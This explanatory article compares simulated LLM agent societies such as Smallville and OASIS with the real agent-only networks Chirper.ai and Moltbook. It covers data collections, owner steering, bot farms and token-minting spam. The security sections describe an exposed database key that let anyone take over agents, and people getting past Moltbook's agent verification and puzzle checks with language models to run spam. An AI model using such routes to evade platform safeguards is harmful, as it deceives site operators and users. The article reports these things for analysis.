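# Did simulated AI agent societies foresee how real agent-only social networks behave?

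## Simulated agent societies and real agent-only networks

An AI agent society is a group of programs that each use a large language model to choose their words and actions, and that interact mainly with one another rather than with people. Researchers built the first ones as experiments. Between 2022 and 2024, they placed agents in simulated towns and social networks, and reported that the agents passed on news, formed ties, took up roles and spread beliefs. Public websites followed, where only AI agents can post and people can watch. Chirper.ai opened in 2023, and Moltbook, by far the larger, opened in January 2026. These networks have produced millions of posts and comments, enough to check which of the simulated patterns also appear outside the laboratory.

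Simulated agent societies and real agent-only networks differ in who controls them. In a sandboxed study, the researchers choose the agents, the setting and the rules, and no outsider can join. On an agent-only network, anyone with the right software can add an agent. That person, the agent's owner, sets it up and writes its persona, and the site's operator writes the rules.

### What a language-model agent is

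A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A chatbot uses the model to answer a person's message, then waits for the next message. An agent combines the same kind of model with software that calls it repeatedly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this software the harness and defines an agentic model as model plus harness. The harness assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, carries out whatever action the reply specifies and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing doesn't need a person to restart it.

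The model stores nothing between calls. An agent can refer to yesterday's conversation only because the harness saved a note of it and added that note to today's prompt. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave differently, depending on what the harness stores, how often it calls the model and which standing instructions it adds.

Researchers in this field often use verbs like "decide" and "remember" to describe agents. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) includes a footnote explaining that such wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency. The same applies to descriptions of every agent on Moltbook.

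### The simulations of 2022 to 2024

The earliest of the simulations, *Social Simulacra* (2022), was a tool for designers of online communities. A planned community may work with twenty test users but go wrong with thousands, so the technique uses a language model to fill it with invented members, 1,000 by default, and the posts they might write. These members were not yet full agents, because the model wrote their posts from short persona descriptions and they carried no experience from one post to the next.

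Park and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that tool, added the loop. Their town, Smallville, is a small game world in the style of *The Sims*. Each of its 25 agents starts with one paragraph about its job and relationships. The harness writes everything an agent observes into a running log. Before each action, it retrieves the entries that score highest on relevance, recency and importance. From time to time, it also has the model draw general conclusions from the log and plan the day ahead. The researchers wanted believable characters, and reported that news and invitations spread through the town from a single planted idea.

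Other researchers modeled a single social process without a simulated town. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, grew a network one member at a time. Each new member was a fresh call to GPT-3.5-turbo, which received a list of the existing members with their numbers of connections and had to pick a fixed number of them to link to. The members did not converse. In a group of opinion studies, including one by Chuang and colleagues (2024), agents exchanged views, and the researchers tracked whether those views moved closer together or further apart.

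The two big simulations of 2024 were designed for large numbers of agents. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated X and Reddit with a recommendation system, follow links that change over time, 21 possible actions and, for each agent, an hourly probability of being online. In the experiments on the spread of rumors, agents had the profiles, follow links and past posts of real users. The system can hold a million agents, though the experiments on group size used from hundreds to tens of thousands.

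Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) put agents into the building game Minecraft. Its headline figure is more than 1,000 agents, but runs of that size overloaded the game server and left agents unresponsive, so the company's results on culture and religion come from a single run with 500. The other group experiments used 50 agents to study friendships, 30 for the division of labor, and 29 for taxes and voting.

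| Simulation | Year | Agents | Setting | What it modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Simulacra* | 2022 | 1,000 personas by default | Planned online communities | How people might use, and misuse, a new forum |
| Smallville (Park and colleagues) | 2023 | 25 | Game town | Believable everyday human behavior |
| Network growth (De Marzo and colleagues) | 2023 | 2,000 or 2,500 (the paper gives both) | List of members and their link counts | How human social networks grow |
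| Opinion studies (Chuang and colleagues, and others) | 2023–2024 | Varies | Exchanges of views | How people's opinions converge or split |
| OASIS (Yang and colleagues) | 2024 | Up to 1 million | Copies of X and Reddit | Rumors, polarization and herding among users |
| Project Sid (Altera) | 2024 | 10 to more than 1,000 | Minecraft | Roles, laws and culture in an "AI civilization" |

The last column shows why these studies are hard to read as predictions. Most set out to imitate people. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested their simulator by repeating three well-known studies of human behavior. *Social Simulacra* offered designers a range of possible outcomes and disclaimed prediction. Altera is a partial exception, since it wanted agents that could build their own civilization and live alongside people, but it drew its benchmarks from human history. The network-growth study comes closest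 to a forecast, because De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia gave the rise of AI-driven networks "like Chirper" as one reason for doing the work. Nobody published a statement of what an agent-only site would look like, so saying that a simulation "foresaw" something can only mean that it reported a pattern that later appeared on such a site. The simulation must also have been public by December 2024, a year before Moltbook. Later simulations can help explain a result but don't count as foresight.

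Imitating people and forecasting agents are different goals, and success at one can mean failure at the other. Some behaviors that researchers treated as defects in their simulations may even be the better forecasts of how real agents behave. Park and colleagues listed overly formal speech, inherited from the language model, among their agents' common errors. In the network study, GPT-3.5-turbo chose some members more often because of their random three-character names, and the researchers had to reshuffle the names, which nobody does on a public site, before the network looked human.

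### Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Chirper.ai is a social network where agents post and reply to each other. Owners write their agents' personas, and the site provides the language models. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts the site's population at about 65,000 agents.

Moltbook looks and works like Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 (several data collections begin on the 27th), and Meta bought it on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. On 6 June 2026 the site's own counter stood at 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified", meaning that an owner had vouched for them. The large gap between the two numbers has a simple source in the way an agent joins:

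1. The owner installs OpenClaw, a free agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs in the background on the owner's machine, takes orders through messaging apps and calls an outside language model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. The owner adds the Moltbook skill. A skill, in OpenClaw, is a set of written instructions for one kind of job. Moltbook's is a text file, skill.md.
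3. The agent registers with a single request to the site, which demands no proof of identity at this point. The owner can then claim the agent through an email address and a post on X. The claim leaves a public trace: *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found an owner's X handle on 97% of the 181,946 agents in its data.
4. Following skill.md, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, the timer that by default makes an OpenClaw agent run through a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes.
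5. At each visit the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and works through it: look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps write a post, leave.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this routine from the instruction files. A third file, rules.md, appeared during their study and limited how often agents may post. Reddit has no real counterpart to these files. Because agents keep downloading the checklist, Moltbook's operator can edit it and, within about half an hour, change the routine of every agent that follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced abrupt changes in traffic to such edits.

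The site works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", such as m/gaming. Other agents vote posts up or down and comment on them, and they can reply to comments, so discussions form trees. The feed can rank posts by score. Agents can follow one another, subscribe to submolts and collect karma, a running tally of the approval they receive. New agents automatically join five featured submolts, including m/general and m/introductions, and these five draw far more attention than the rest.

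It is uncertain whether Moltbook's agents all run on the same software and whether they have persistent memory. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, state that all the agents in their data run on OpenClaw. Moltbook's records have a field for each agent's software, but *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found it empty for all 171,700 accounts in its copy of the data, so the site's data cannot confirm this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that the data also cannot show how far owners steer their agents. Researchers also disagree about memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues say that they have agent-level memory and that Smallville's agents do not. The claim about Smallville is hard to accept, because its design is based on a stored log of each agent's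 experience.

### The data from Moltbook

Anyone can request Moltbook's posts and comments through its API, and many research groups have done so. The earliest collections cover only the launch. Li and colleagues used one that ends on 8 February; *Autoreflection* (2026) describes its contents in detail. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) released another that covers almost the same days and contains about half of the posts then on the site. *Interaction Theater* (2026) merged three early collections.

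Longer series came in the spring. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran what they call a 40-day crawl, although its dates span 42 days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) has data to the end of March and is unusually clear about its gaps. It includes about 93% of the posts and 79% of the comments that the site reported. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) documents a collection that is still growing. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison with Reddit, has data to the end of July. The longest series is in the October revision of the study by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, two of whom also ran the 2023 network-growth simulation.

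| Collection | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 27 Jan – 8 Feb | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | about 39,700 |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 28 Jan – 8 Feb | 370,737 | 3,882,705 | 46,872 |
| *Interaction Theater* | first weeks | 800,730 | 3,530,443 | 22,651 (commenting) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 Jan – 9 Mar | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 120,811 (posting) |
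| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 27 Jan – 29 Mar | about 2.2 million | about 11.3 million | 175,036 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 Jan – 14 Apr | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 175,886 (posting) |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 28 Jan – 31 Jul | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | no total given |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 Jan – 6 Oct | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 |

Post counts in the table rise with time, but comment counts do not. Gautam and colleagues have twice as many posts as the Passau group and less than a fifth of the comments. Moltbook's interface returns at most 100 comments per request, so the total depends heavily on how many further requests a crawler makes to collect the rest. Spam also distorts the total. De Marzo and colleagues found that bots had flooded 0.8% of posts with roughly 10 million comments, about half of all they had stored, and removed those posts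 before their analysis. Any average number of comments per post or per agent is hard to trust without knowing how the researchers handled both problems.

The collections also overlap, since all of them copy the same site and *Interaction Theater* reuses earlier copies. When two studies agree, they have often counted the same posts. All the collections also over-represent the period around the site's launch. De Marzo and colleagues report that weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 in the first weeks and later fell to less than a tenth of that. About 175,000 agents had posted or commented by the end of March, and the total rose by only about 10,000 over the next six months. Claims about how "Moltbook agents" behave therefore mostly describe agents that arrived in the site's first two months.

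### Four verdicts and a baseline

Comparing a simulated pattern with the field data has four possible outcomes. The pattern is *anticipated* if it was reported in a simulation and later appeared in the real networks. One example is heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the typical one. The 2023 simulation produced them in the number of links per member, and De Marzo and colleagues found them in 2026 in comments per post and in the size of submolts.

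A pattern is *missed* if the networks showed it and no simulation had reported it. Low reciprocity is an example. Reciprocity is the share of directed links, such as "A replied to B", that have a matching link in the other direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured it at 3.3% on Moltbook, and none of the simulations in the table had reported reciprocity that low.

*Contradicted* is the harshest verdict and requires comparable conditions. Yang and colleagues reported that their agents' opinions grew more extreme as they interacted on a simulated feed. On Moltbook, where agents also read and answer one another's posts, Li and colleagues looked for socialization, meaning lasting change in an agent's behavior caused by interacting with other agents, and found almost none. Votes and conversations with other agents hardly changed what an agent wrote. But their data cover only thirteen days, so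 they would have missed slower change.

The remaining verdict, *untested*, applies where the real networks lack the conditions that produced the pattern in simulation. Altera gave 25 agents a constitution with a 20% tax and let them vote on amendments. Payments fell to about 9% after they voted for lower rates. Moltbook has no taxes and holds no votes on its rules, so its agents' behavior can't confirm or refute this result.

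A simulation's match with a real pattern may still count for very little, because some patterns were easy to guess. The test is a human-forum baseline, meaning what someone who knew only Reddit or Twitter and had read no simulation would have expected of Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected figures for such a baseline from earlier research. On Reddit, 30% to 60% of interactions are reciprocal, posters take part in roughly 30% to 40% of the threads that result from their posts, and downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. On Twitter, 22% of follow relationships are mutual. Activity is heavy-tailed on nearly all human platforms.

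By this standard, the 2023 simulation deserves little credit for the heavy tails on Moltbook, since anyone familiar with Reddit would have expected them. The low reciprocity is different because neither the baseline nor the simulations predicted it. The baseline is hard to beat on Moltbook because the site copies Reddit's layout and its agents run on models trained on human text, so some resemblance to human forums should appear however the agents interact.

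Simulations can beat the baseline only where they showed agents behaving differently from people, and a few did. In an experiment on a human platform, a single early upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents, which followed the crowd more readily than the people had. Someone who knew Reddit would have expected herding on Moltbook, but not stronger herding than among people.

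## Human owners, scripts and token promotion behind the accounts

Any comparison between the simulations and Moltbook depends on who produced Moltbook's posts. In a sandboxed study, researchers start every agent and the agents stay until the run ends, whereas Moltbook's agents are set up by people with their own aims. Some of these people steer their agents closely, post in an agent's name, run scripts through the site's interface or promote digital tokens. Most accounts stop posting within weeks. A simulation might have foreseen this behavior, which also limits what every other pattern on the site can show about agents.

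### What an owner controls

An agent that runs unattended still reflects its owner's choices. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of the site, describes the text files in which owners write an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and notes for the next session. Some owners probably write precise rules, while others give the agent wide latitude. An owner can also tell the agent to post on a given subject, or bypass it and send text to the site by hand or by script. Posts made in any of these ways look the same in the public data.

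Passing as an agent took little effort. A researcher at the security firm Tenable (2026) joined while posing as a bot, and nobody seemed to notice. The researcher's first post drew no replies. A second, in m/general, immediately drew three, all of them spam. One invited the newcomer to join a "church" by running an installation command, and another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring posters to solve a math puzzle before a new post became visible. But a person can give such a puzzle to a language model, and *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run high-volume spam.

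### The exposed database

In Moltbook's first days, an outsider could post as somebody else's agent. 404 Media reported on 31 January that an open database let anyone take control of any agent. The security firm Wiz had found the same flaw independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook* explains how it worked. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and its web page's code contained a Supabase key. This is normal, because access rules inside the database usually restrict what someone with the key can read or change, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone who copied the key could read and change the whole database, including the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

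Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next morning. After the first two repairs, Wiz could still rewrite a live post, and did so as a test. That edit is the only tampering Wiz documents. The extent of any other tampering is unknown, and it could have affected votes and karma as well as text. All the large collections of Moltbook data cover these dates.

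The repairs stopped outsiders from taking over agents through the database, but people could still pose as agents. Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's work, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

### Posting rhythm as a test of autonomy

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) of Tsinghua University tried to make that distinction from timing alone. Li was not part of the team behind the socialization study. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so at irregular times. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between successive posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly even spacing and about 1 for posts that arrive at random. Li read values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values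 above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and drew no conclusion from values in between.

The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents in the fourteen days to 10 February. Only 9,838 agents had written the five posts that Li required for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The autonomous-looking group is therefore about 1,510 agents, or 2.7% of all that posted. The method cannot classify the 82% that posted fewer than five times.

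The shares also changed a great deal between versions of the paper. In Li's first version, dated 7 February, 26.5% of agents looked autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Li attributes the shift to a longer observation period and the exclusion of comments from the calculation. The first version also scored agents with only three posts. Three posts give only two intervals, which limits the coefficient to about 1.4 however erratic the agent is, so short histories make agents look more regular than they are.

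### Why a heartbeat need not look regular

The method assumes that a heartbeat produces evenly spaced posts, which is doubtful even without human intervention, because Moltbook's checklist does not require an agent to post on every visit. Suppose an agent visits exactly on schedule and posts with probability *p* on each visit. The number of visits from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). This coefficient is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three visits out of four. For an agent that posts on one visit in ten, it is 0.95, just short of Li's threshold for human prompting, although no person has intervened.

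The schedule also varied. The programmer Simon Willison copied the original instruction, which told agents to check the site if at least four hours had passed since the last check, so longer gaps were allowed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's observation period. An agent that followed its instructions exactly and posted on every visit, for equally long before and after the change, would have a coefficient of about 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

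Owners also affect when their agents run. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent in a week. When a session failed, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Outsiders cannot see these schedules or restarts. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) treats the heartbeats of individual accounts as unobserved and looks only for rhythms in the activity of the whole site. Its analysis allows that agents may drift out of step with one another and hide even those rhythms.

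Scheduled and prompted activity are also hard to separate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that ran OpenClaw agents, reports that they rarely used their timers to act independently and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Most actions that seemed autonomous involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. This supports Li's broad conclusion that people were heavily involved, but makes it less plausible that agents divide cleanly into two groups.

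The opposite error is also possible, since a simple script on a timer would score as autonomous. Li grouped posts by similar content, and one group consisted of 156 posts about a token scheme called "CLAW Mint". Agents with regular timing wrote 64% of them.

Independent evidence could settle some of these doubts, but it has become weaker. In the first version, 28.5% of the most irregular agents had owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular ones, and irregular agents also wrote more promotional text. In the revised version, neither owner profiles nor the content markers are significantly associated with timing. Li acknowledges this, and also that there is no set of posts with known origins to check the method against. The argument in the revised paper therefore relies mainly on the shutdown.

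### The shutdown as a natural experiment

After the database exposure, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key, so an agent could return only once its owner had reconfigured it. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that affects two groups differently without being arranged by researchers. If agents with irregular timing have attentive owners, those agents should return sooner. Li reports that they did. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

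The comparison uses an overall figure of 36.9%, which almost matches the human-influenced share in the paper's first version. The revised share is 54.8%, which would make the difference much smaller. The paper also contains the opposite account of who came back first. In a separate analysis, the autonomous share rises from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li explains that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people did, but this explanation conflicts with the key reset.

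The reported shutdown dates are also inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour gap, but the times given, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. Wiz was still editing a live post seven hours after the supposed shutdown. A shutdown one day later would give 44 hours, but Li's data include 101 comments that four accounts made on 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues see a burst of activity on 1–2 February. The site may not have been fully offline throughout.

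If it was, the outage distorted the scores. An agent with thirty intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of 1.3, well inside the human-influenced range, and Li describes no step that removes the gap. Even without this distortion, the result would show only which owners noticed the outage quickly, and an attentive owner can have a fully automatic agent.

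The 15.3% figure is best read as the share of frequent posters that posted at a steady rhythm. It sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how many agents ran without human prompting.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post or comment, looked up its author's timing score, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart. Li classed a theme as human-seeded if that first author scored above 1.0 or if the theme became less than half as common.

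| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall after the restart | Li's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
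| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

From this, Li concludes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent and that the famous posts were probably human performances. The classification of "my human" is the best supported, because Moltbook's skill.md suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The rest of the argument is weaker, because only four of the first authors have a timing score. Since 84.7% of all scored agents fall outside the autonomous range, four agents picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time.

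The keywords are also broad. "Existence" and "awareness" count as signs of the consciousness theme, and the earliest match is a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. A theme can become rarer because it has lost its novelty or because other posts crowd it out, and promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total after the restart. Li attributes a 3.9-fold fall in "my human" to a disruption of the site's suggestions, but treats smaller falls in other themes as evidence of human effort. The origin of Crustafarianism remains disputed.

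The evidence of staging is stronger for what people saw outside the site. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that much of what spread most widely about Moltbook on X was fabricated, including a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Screenshots from the launch are therefore poor evidence of what agents do. It is still uncertain whether people also started the themes on Moltbook itself.

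### How many people stood behind the agents

Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents in the database but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner, and described the site as largely "humans operating fleets of bots." By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of the 106,916 X handles linked to agent profiles had more than one agent.

The two counts cover different populations. Wiz divided all registrations by the number of owners on record. Li's first version, with data from a few days later, counted only agents with posts and found close to one agent per owner. Registering an agent and claiming it are separate steps, as the joining instructions on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw skills, confirm. Registration had no rate limit when Wiz looked, so a short program could create huge numbers of agents that nobody claimed.

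| Source | Period in 2026 | Agents counted | Number of agents | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | 31 January | All registered | 1.5 million | about 17,000 |
| Li, first version | to 5 February | Those that had posted | 22,020 | 18,651 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | to 9 March | Those with a linked X handle | about 107,000 | 106,916 |

Most of the 1.5 million agents were probably empty registrations, and more owners joined during February. The figure of 88 agents per owner is therefore a poor guide to the accounts that wrote the posts.

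However, one person can hold many X handles, and someone with fifty would appear in the Passau data as fifty owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1% of the linked handles had neither a profile picture nor a biography, and that the typical handle had no followers. In Li's first version, 6.7% of handles consisted of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatically created accounts. Agent names also suggest that some people ran many agents. About 31% of the posting agents belonged to groups with the same base name, such as the 167 called "coalition_node" plus a number. Some of these shared names will be coincidences, but Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far when they infer from the handles that Moltbook had no bot farms.

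### Accounts that post faster than any heartbeat

Li's data contain what looks like a bot farm. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. That was 32.4% of the comments Li had collected up to that date. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. They mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment is easy to see. Li concludes that a single person ran all four, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could also mean several operators or a script with many templates. In the following days their share fell to 0.5%, while other fast accounts appeared. One of these wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

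Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for the same kind of activity over a longer period. They measured the time between successive actions, counting both posts and comments, for the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their crawl. Of the 545,833 intervals, 26.1% were shorter than one second. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. A single agent that reads a post, sends it to a language model and waits for the reply cannot work at that speed. Either many copies ran in parallel or a script sent text prepared in advance.

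Of these 100 accounts, 99 had irregular timing by the same measure Li used, the coefficient of variation. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the irregularity as a sign of automation, because the accounts act in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, whereas Li interprets it as a sign of human involvement. The calculations differ somewhat, since Li left out comments and discarded intervals under one second. Both interpretations can also be true of one account if a person starts a script, lets it run and starts it again the next day, so irregular timing alone doesn't show whether a person is typing or launching a program.

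These accounts do not follow the half-hourly routine of reading the feed and perhaps replying, which matters for comparisons with simulations. They can dominate any statistic that counts comments, but they have less effect on statistics about pairs of agents. Li recalculated reciprocity without the four heaviest commenters and got essentially the same result.

### Token minting in the largest community

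Owners had a financial reason to automate posting. A cryptocurrency token associated with Moltbook rose by 1,800% around the site's launch, and other token schemes used the site's posts directly. Zerhoudi and colleagues classify 64.1% of posts in m/general as automated token minting. A typical one is a line of code that names a scheme, a token and an amount to create, such as 100 units of "claw", without addressing another agent or inviting a reply.

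Minting made up about 533,000 of the community's 831,889 posts, and roughly four in ten posts in the entire crawl. Posting reached 148,897 a day around 11–12 February. Moltbook introduced a filter two days later, which reduced minting for a while.

The exact share of cryptocurrency posts in m/general is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 64.1% overall, but their weekly figures range from 15.1% to 55.2%. A few days with enormous volume could explain the difference if the weekly figures are averages of daily percentages, but they do not say how they calculated them. Even if the share is much lower than 64.1%, analyses of what "agents" write about, how long their posts are or how many replies they get will partly describe minting code unless researchers remove it.

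Moltbook's own spam label misses at least three-quarters of the minting posts, because it marks only 131,657 posts in the crawl. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that m/general would fall from 63% to about 23% of all posts without minting, but that figure still counts the minting posts in the total. Removing them from the total too gives m/general a share of about 38%.

### Agents that went silent

Zerhoudi and colleagues report two dropout rates, which appear to cover different populations. The 92.7% rate is for agents with at least five posts or comments. Of these 53,809 agents, 49,891 did nothing in the last two days of the crawl. They do not state the population for the 96.5% rate, but it fits all 120,852 agents in the data, including those that appeared once or twice, because it would leave about 4,200 active agents, slightly more than the 3,918 in the smaller group.

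Two days is a short cutoff for declaring an agent gone, since an agent that posts weekly would usually count as a dropout. Zerhoudi and colleagues' comparison with Reddit, whose communities keep 50% to 60% of new users beyond the first week, is also loose, because the Reddit figure covers a fixed period after newcomers join and the Moltbook figure does not. The general picture is still credible because it matches the long decline in weekly activity that De Marzo and colleagues recorded. In Li's data, 474 of the 629 agents that looked autonomous in the first ten days posted nothing in the next five.

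The data do not show why agents stop. An owner may have lost interest, switched off the computer or stopped paying for the language model, or a script may have finished its job. The largest group of dropouts in the Passau data was last active on 1–2 February, and many of their owners may never have reconfigured them after the key reset. None of these possible causes involves interaction between agents, so a high dropout rate is not evidence that agents stopped because interacting with other agents was unrewarding.

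### Missed by the simulations, expected from human forums

The main simulations of 2022 to 2024 did not include outside owners with competing aims. Researchers supplied all the personas. Agents in OASIS could go offline for a while but never quit, and members in the network-growth study joined but never left. *Social Simulacra* comes closest because it was meant to show designers how members might misuse a forum, but it generated the misbehavior of invented members and did not model an operator who floods a site for profit. None of these simulations reported the combination of hidden operators, mass token posting and rapid abandonment seen on Moltbook, though a less prominent simulation may have included spammers or departures.

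The verdict is therefore *missed*. The omission was reasonable for researchers studying how agents interact without outside interference, but it makes their results a poor guide to a site that anyone can join.

The human-forum baseline does better. Spam, fake accounts and coordinated commenting are familiar from human social media, where researchers had studied automated accounts for more than a decade. Someone who knew only Reddit would have expected all three on a new site with free registration, no rate limits and a token to promote, and would have expected many newcomers to leave. They would not have expected the scale, since minting code made up about four in ten posts over the first six weeks.

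## Spreading news, forming ties and organizing events

The best-known results on agent societies come from Smallville, a simulated town with no spammers, crypto tokens or absent owners. Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news there. After two simulated days, they counted how many agents had heard each one, how many pairs of agents knew each other and how many agents had attended a party. There is data on similar behavior on Moltbook, but rarely on the same measures. The closest real case to the party is a gathering in a San Francisco park, organized by agents in the AI Village, a separate public experiment.

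### How a Smallville agent works

Smallville's agents run on GPT-3.5-turbo, which can process only a limited amount of text at once. An agent's history soon exceeds that limit, so the software around the model has to record everything and select what to give the model.

The record, called the memory stream, is a list of short sentences, each with the times it was created and last used. It begins with the agent's one-paragraph biography, which the software splits into separate memories. John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, starts with one memory about his family, another about the old couple next door, and so on. As the agent moves around town, the software adds whatever happens within the agent's visual range, including its own actions and conversations.

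Before the agent acts or speaks, the software scores every memory in three ways. Recency falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the memory was last in use. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is new: cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking someone on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with equal weight:

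score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt, so a memory of yesterday's invitation can outrank one of this morning's breakfast if it is important and relevant enough.

Reflection adds general conclusions to the stream. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model receives the 100 latest memories and proposes three questions about them. The software retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the memories it used. In one example, Park and colleagues asked the agent playing Klaus, a student, to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. The agent picked the neighbor it passed most often when it had only raw observations, but with reflections it picked Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

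The model plans an agent's day in five to eight blocks, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans go into the memory stream too. At each time step, the model reads the agent's new observations and decides whether the agent should continue with the plan or react. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction is a conversation, the model writes each line using the dialogue so far and the speaker's memories of the other agent.

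An agent attends the party only if it hears about the party in a conversation, the software retrieves that conversation when the model plans the agent's day, and the plan sends the agent to the right place at the right time.

### The two-day run

Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who works at Hobbs Cafe, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. They gave Sam the intention to run for mayor, and Maria a crush on Klaus. The agents' biographies also gave them families, friends and neighbors. At the start, no other agent knew about the party or Sam's candidacy, and the researchers did not intervene after that.

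Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the cafe with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come along. At the end, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both pieces of news. The number of agents who knew about the party had risen from one to 13, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight. For every positive answer, the researchers found a conversation in the agent's memory that had supplied the information.

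These interviews could also miss knowledge that an agent had. In one, Rajiv's agent said it had not followed the election closely, although its memory stream contained the news of Sam's candidacy. Tom's agent planned to discuss the election at Isabella's party but was unsure whether there was a party.

Five of the twelve agents who received Isabella's party invitation came. Three cited other commitments, such as an upcoming art show. The remaining four expressed interest when the researchers asked, but had not included the party in their plans for the day.

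The researchers asked each agent at the start and again at the end whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a tie only if both agents said yes. Network density, the share of possible pairs that have a tie, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Twenty-five agents form 300 pairs, so the number of ties rose from about 50 to 222. The average agent went from 4 acquaintances to almost 18.

All these figures come from a single run, which cost thousands of dollars in model fees. A second run with the same seeds might have filled the cafe or left it empty, and the paper doesn't show how much the numbers vary between runs. The agents also rarely turned down a suggestion, which probably made them more likely to accept invitations.

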